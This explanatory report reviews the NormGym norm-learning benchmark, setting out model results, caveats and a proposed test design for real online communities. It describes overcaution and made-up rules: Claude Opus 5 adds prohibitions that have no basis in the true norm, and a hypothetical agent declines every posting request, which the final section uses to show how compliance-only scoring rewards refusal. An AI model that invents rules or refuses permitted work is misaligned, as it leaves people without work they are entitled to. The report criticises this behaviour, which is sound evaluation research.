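The NormGym test by Li and colleagues comes closest to separating all four abilities. A newcomer moves around a small grid, such as the floor plan of a café, with five to nine other agents. Each agent wears an orange, green or blue shirt, which marks its social group. The community enforces one of 50 arbitrary norms, which fall into four families:

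| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs two steps left from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right |

Each model went through three stages for every norm:

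1. It spent 200 steps in the café. At each step it saw a picture of the room and a list of positions, then moved one square or waited. It also wrote down its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. One of the other agents ignored the norm, so there were violations to observe. Any agent that broke the norm got a red X for one step, and a newcomer that did so also lost points.
2. It returned to the café for three test episodes with new starting positions and goals. It kept its final guess at the norm, but not its memory of the learning stage, and could no longer revise the guess.
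3. It did three more episodes under the same norm on a layout it had never seen, such as a bank or a library.

In each test episode, the newcomer had to reach a place, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. The shortest route always broke the norm, so an agent that ignored the norm couldn't comply by luck. Li and colleagues counted an episode as a joint success only if the newcomer achieved both goals without breaking the norm.

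### How well models did

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success on unseen layouts | Goals achieved in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human performance on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller models that anyone can download managed at most 4%.

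When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm, it failed in only 9.3% of café episodes, so it could follow almost any of these rules while doing its task. Most of its failures when it had to infer the norm must therefore have come from not knowing the rule. The difference was largest for queues, where its joint success was 20.8% when it had to infer the norm and 91.7% when told. The small drop on unseen layouts suggests that a model could usually apply a norm in a new place once it had stated it.

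Li and colleagues' 88% figure for humans reflects only the best performance on each norm. Each of 50 people tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each one. If every person had a 40% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 87% of the time. The 88% therefore shows that people can learn most of these norms, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but it doesn't show that the average person does better than Claude Opus 5.

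The ranking of the top two models is also uncertain. Each model had only one learning stage per norm, and all six test episodes for that norm relied on the guess from that stage, so a lucky or unlucky guess counted six times. Claude Opus 5 was far ahead on queues, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on café allocation norms (48.5% to 30.3%).

All the models were also told in their instructions that the group followed a social norm and that the newcomer's goal was to infer it, which a newcomer to a forum may not be told. NormGym therefore doesn't test whether an agent would think to look for a rule. However, the models had to put the norm into words to carry it into the test, which would disadvantage an agent that could imitate correct behavior but not describe it.

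### Learning from other agents' mistakes

Li and colleagues tracked what the models learned by having GPT-5.6 Sol rate, from 1 to 7, how closely each written guess matched the true norm. The stronger models improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although they kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. Human raters agreed with 70% of the ratings they checked, but they had seen GPT-5.6 Sol's reasons first, which may have swayed them.

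The newcomer's guesses improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model revised this rule only when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

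Every violation in NormGym brings an immediate red X, so a single unpenalised move was enough to refute that belief. Even if the community had penalised only 5% of violations, the chance of seeing 173 in a row go unpenalised would have been 0.95^173, or about 1 in 7,000. Weak evidence can't excuse this mistake as it might on Reddit, where a surviving post is only weak evidence of what the rules allow.

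The models' memory design may explain part of the pattern. Their text record covered the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps when the newcomer itself had been penalised. Another agent's red X appeared only in the picture for that step and left no written trace unless the model mentioned it in its reasoning. An agent with a full log of who did what and who was penalised might learn more from others.

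An agent that learns mainly from its own violations has to break a community's rules to discover them. But most people in the human test reported that they relied on watching others, or relied equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

Models also inferred norms that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5's final guess often contained four or more rules, and 43% of its rules had no basis in the true norm. For one queue, it correctly worked out where to stand and when to move forward, but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. Joint success hardly penalises invented rules, because an agent can avoid an area for no reason and still finish its task. In a real community, an agent that invented many prohibitions would leave useful work undone or ask moderators about rules they had never made.

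### Whether training helps

Li and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn norms. They trained it separately for each family, using 33 of the 50 norms in total, and tested it on the other 17. The training exercises asked it to do one of the following:

| Exercise | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|
| No training | 0% |
| Pick the community's norm from a list | 3.9% |
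| Choose an action that complies | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0% |
| Both choose actions and judge others' moves | 13.7% |

The best result amounts to 7 successes in 51 episodes. Part of the gain may come from the model getting better at the task itself, since the share of goals it achieved rose from 23.5% to 44.1%.

The model learned the exercises. For example, its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 79.9% on norms it hadn't trained on. But in the full test, its guesses still barely changed after it saw what others did. It could answer a question about another agent's behavior, but it didn't use that behavior to correct its own beliefs. A larger model might gain more from the same training, but the researchers didn't test this.

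### Why two studies disagree about copying

In the debate community that Wynn and colleagues studied, newcomers copied members' personal habits along with the norm. NormGym seems to give the opposite result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still had 100% joint success on six of them but did worse on the other two, which forbade particular doors. In one of those cases, it inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the pauses.

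The two experiments differ in many ways that could explain this:

| | NormGym | Debate community |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 3 4B, with its drafts edited by GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B |
| Feedback | A red X immediately after a particular move | "No response." to a whole message |
| Others' violations | Visible | None, because members always complied |
| Norms tested | Only those the model had already learned perfectly | Included norms that newcomers often failed to learn |
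| Who had the habit | All the other agents | Individual members |
| What counted as failure | Breaking the norm or not finishing | Copying a habit |

The choice of norms favours GPT-5.6 Sol, since it had already learned these eight without difficulty. Its overall joint success was only 44.0%, and a distraction might do more damage when it is still unsure of the norm. The feedback also makes NormGym easier, because a red X shows which move broke the norm, whereas a refusal to talk could be a response to anything in a 200-word message.

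Having every agent share the habit should have made NormGym harder, because the newcomer couldn't find a member who lacked it. But for some norms the habit was to leave by the same door, and the newcomer's task already specified which door to use. It had a clear instruction not to copy the others. In the debate community, one of the editing modules was told to make each draft consistent with members' communication patterns, so it was partly following instructions when it copied their habits. Those instructions can't fully explain the copying, because modules told to find the norm also copied habits, though somewhat less.

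The most important difference is probably the scoring. An agent that paused after every move could still reach its goals within 100 steps and would count as a joint success. The NormGym result therefore shows that the habit usually didn't stop GPT-5.6 Sol from following the norm, but the model may still have copied the habit. The false rules in the models' final guesses suggest that the models have trouble separating norms from other patterns. Researchers could settle the question by putting GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate community and counting how often it copies habits.

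### Artificial norms and real communities

With artificial norms, researchers know the true rule, and a model can't have learned in advance which one applies. Sanctions are consistent, so a wrong guess is the model's error and not the result of a moderator missing a violation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies real communities, where feedback is noisy, members behave inconsistently and norms change.

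Artificial norms may also be harder to infer than real ones in one respect, because many real rules have a purpose that helps an agent guess them. An agent can't use the purpose of a café, for example, to guess that people in orange shirts should leave by the left door. Claude Opus 5's joint success rate of 55.3% therefore doesn't show how often it would comply in a real forum, where the rate could be higher or lower.

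Tests based on real communities use realistic rules, but moderators miss breaches and disagree with each other, which is the subject of *The Gray Area* (2026). These tests also risk contamination, where a model's training data included the test's answers or other material that gives them away. For example, the situations in *Social Chemistry 101* come from sources including two subreddits and the advice column Dear Abby, according to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025). A model may have been trained on the original posts and letters along with the replies.

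Leaving communities out of a system's own training doesn't ensure that it has to infer their rules. *MoMoE* (2025) describes a moderation system tested on 30 subreddits that its specialist models hadn't trained on. But the removed comments came from the public 2016–17 dataset, which could have been in the underlying language models' training data. The 30 also included r/BlackPeopleTwitter and r/pokemontrades, whose unwritten rules Chandrasekharan and colleagues had published in 2018. A model trained on their paper could apply those rules without inferring them.

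Prior knowledge of a community helps an agent that will work there, but it makes the agent's test score a misleading predictor of how the agent will do in a new forum or a private company chat that it has read nothing about. Artificial norms can also end up in training data. The NormGym paper lists all 50 of its norms, so researchers will need to write new ones to test models trained after its publication.

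### A test for real communities

A better test would use real communities and cases that no model could have seen. Several existing tests include parts of the design described below, but none appears to combine them all.

The test should use communities that formed after the model's training data ends, or private ones whose members agree to take part. Within each community, the agent should get evidence from before a certain date and be tested on cases from after it. This keeps the answers out of the evidence and shows whether the agent notices when a rule changes.

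Acceptable and unacceptable cases must come from the same period. Otherwise a model can score well by recognising the date instead of the breach, as may have happened with Kim and colleagues' phrase scores. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes an "era leak". The researchers had paired removed posts from an older dataset with kept posts they collected themselves, and had to rebuild their first collection after it failed their own audit.

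The test should also include drafts that are acceptable in one community and not in another, like the comment with the coffee link. An agent that relies on general manners will give the same answer for both communities, so it will get one right and score 50% without having learned anything about either. The test should therefore give credit only when the agent is right about both. Kachwala and colleagues designed PluRule around such differences between communities, but each of its pairs consists of two comments from the same discussion.

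To find the right answers, researchers could pay several moderators from each community to judge the drafts privately. They shouldn't post the drafts to find out, because that would repeat the mistake of the r/changemyview experiment. If the moderators agree, the test has a reliable answer. If they disagree, the best response for an agent may be to ask, and the test can score whether it does.

To separate learning from recall, the agent should judge similar sets of drafts with increasing amounts of evidence. It could start with only the community's name, then see the posted rules, then 10 past decisions, then 100, and finally the moderators' explanation of the rule. Suppose an agent gets 40% of pairs right from the community's name alone, 42% after 100 decisions and 85% after the explanation. It has good prior knowledge and can follow a stated rule, but has learned almost nothing from the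 decisions. An agent that improved from 10% to 55% after seeing the same decisions would be a better choice for an unfamiliar community, even if the two had similar scores in well-known ones.

Researchers could also secretly swap in past decisions from a different community. If the agent's score doesn't fall, it wasn't using the decisions. In a related check, Mazzoni and Failla replaced the names of policy categories in their moderation tests with arbitrary labels so that a model couldn't rely on what the names meant.

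The number of communities matters more than the number of drafts from each. An agent that misunderstands one forum's rule will get many drafts wrong for the same reason, so 20 drafts from each of 50 forums would be more informative than 1,000 from one.

### Why compliance alone rewards doing nothing

Finally, the test should require the agent to complete a useful task as well as classify drafts. The task could be answering a question or, as in RepoNormBench from He and colleagues, submitting a working patch. Without a task, an agent can get a perfect compliance score by never acting.

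In NormGym, Li and colleagues trained simple game-playing programs from scratch, without a language model. When there were no penalties for violations or collisions, one program achieved all its goals in the café but had a joint success rate of only 6.7%. With penalties, it waited on 55.4% of steps, did nothing but wait in about a fifth of its episodes, and achieved only 10.7% of its goals. Its joint success rate rose only to 8.0%.

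Two invented agents show how much the choice of score matters. Each receives 100 requests to post in a community whose rules allow 80 of the posts and forbid 20. Agent A declines every request. Agent B makes 72 of the 80 allowed posts and five of the 20 forbidden ones, and declines the rest.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled without a breach | 100% | 95% |
| Allowed posts made | 0% | 90% |
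| Forbidden posts declined | 100% | 75% |
| Correct decisions overall | 20% | 87% |

On compliance alone, Agent A wins. A better score would give one point for each allowed post, take away five for each breach, and take away half a point for each allowed post that the agent declined. Declining a forbidden post would score zero. The totals are then:

- Agent A: 80 × (−0.5) = −40
- Agent B: 72 × 1 − 5 × 5 − 8 × 0.5 = 43

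Without the penalty for needless refusals, Agent A would score zero, the same as an agent that faced only forbidden requests and rightly declined them all. The forbidden requests test whether an agent will give up on a task that the rules don't allow. NormGym can't test this because every episode has a route that complies.

The penalty for a breach should depend on the setting. Agent B stays ahead unless a breach does more harm than about 22 allowed posts do good. A leaked medical record could plausibly do that much harm, but a missing tag is unlikely to. Researchers should publish the number of each kind of mistake as well as the total, so that a community can apply its own penalties. They should also count the agent's questions separately and deduct a little for each one it could have answered from evidence it already had.
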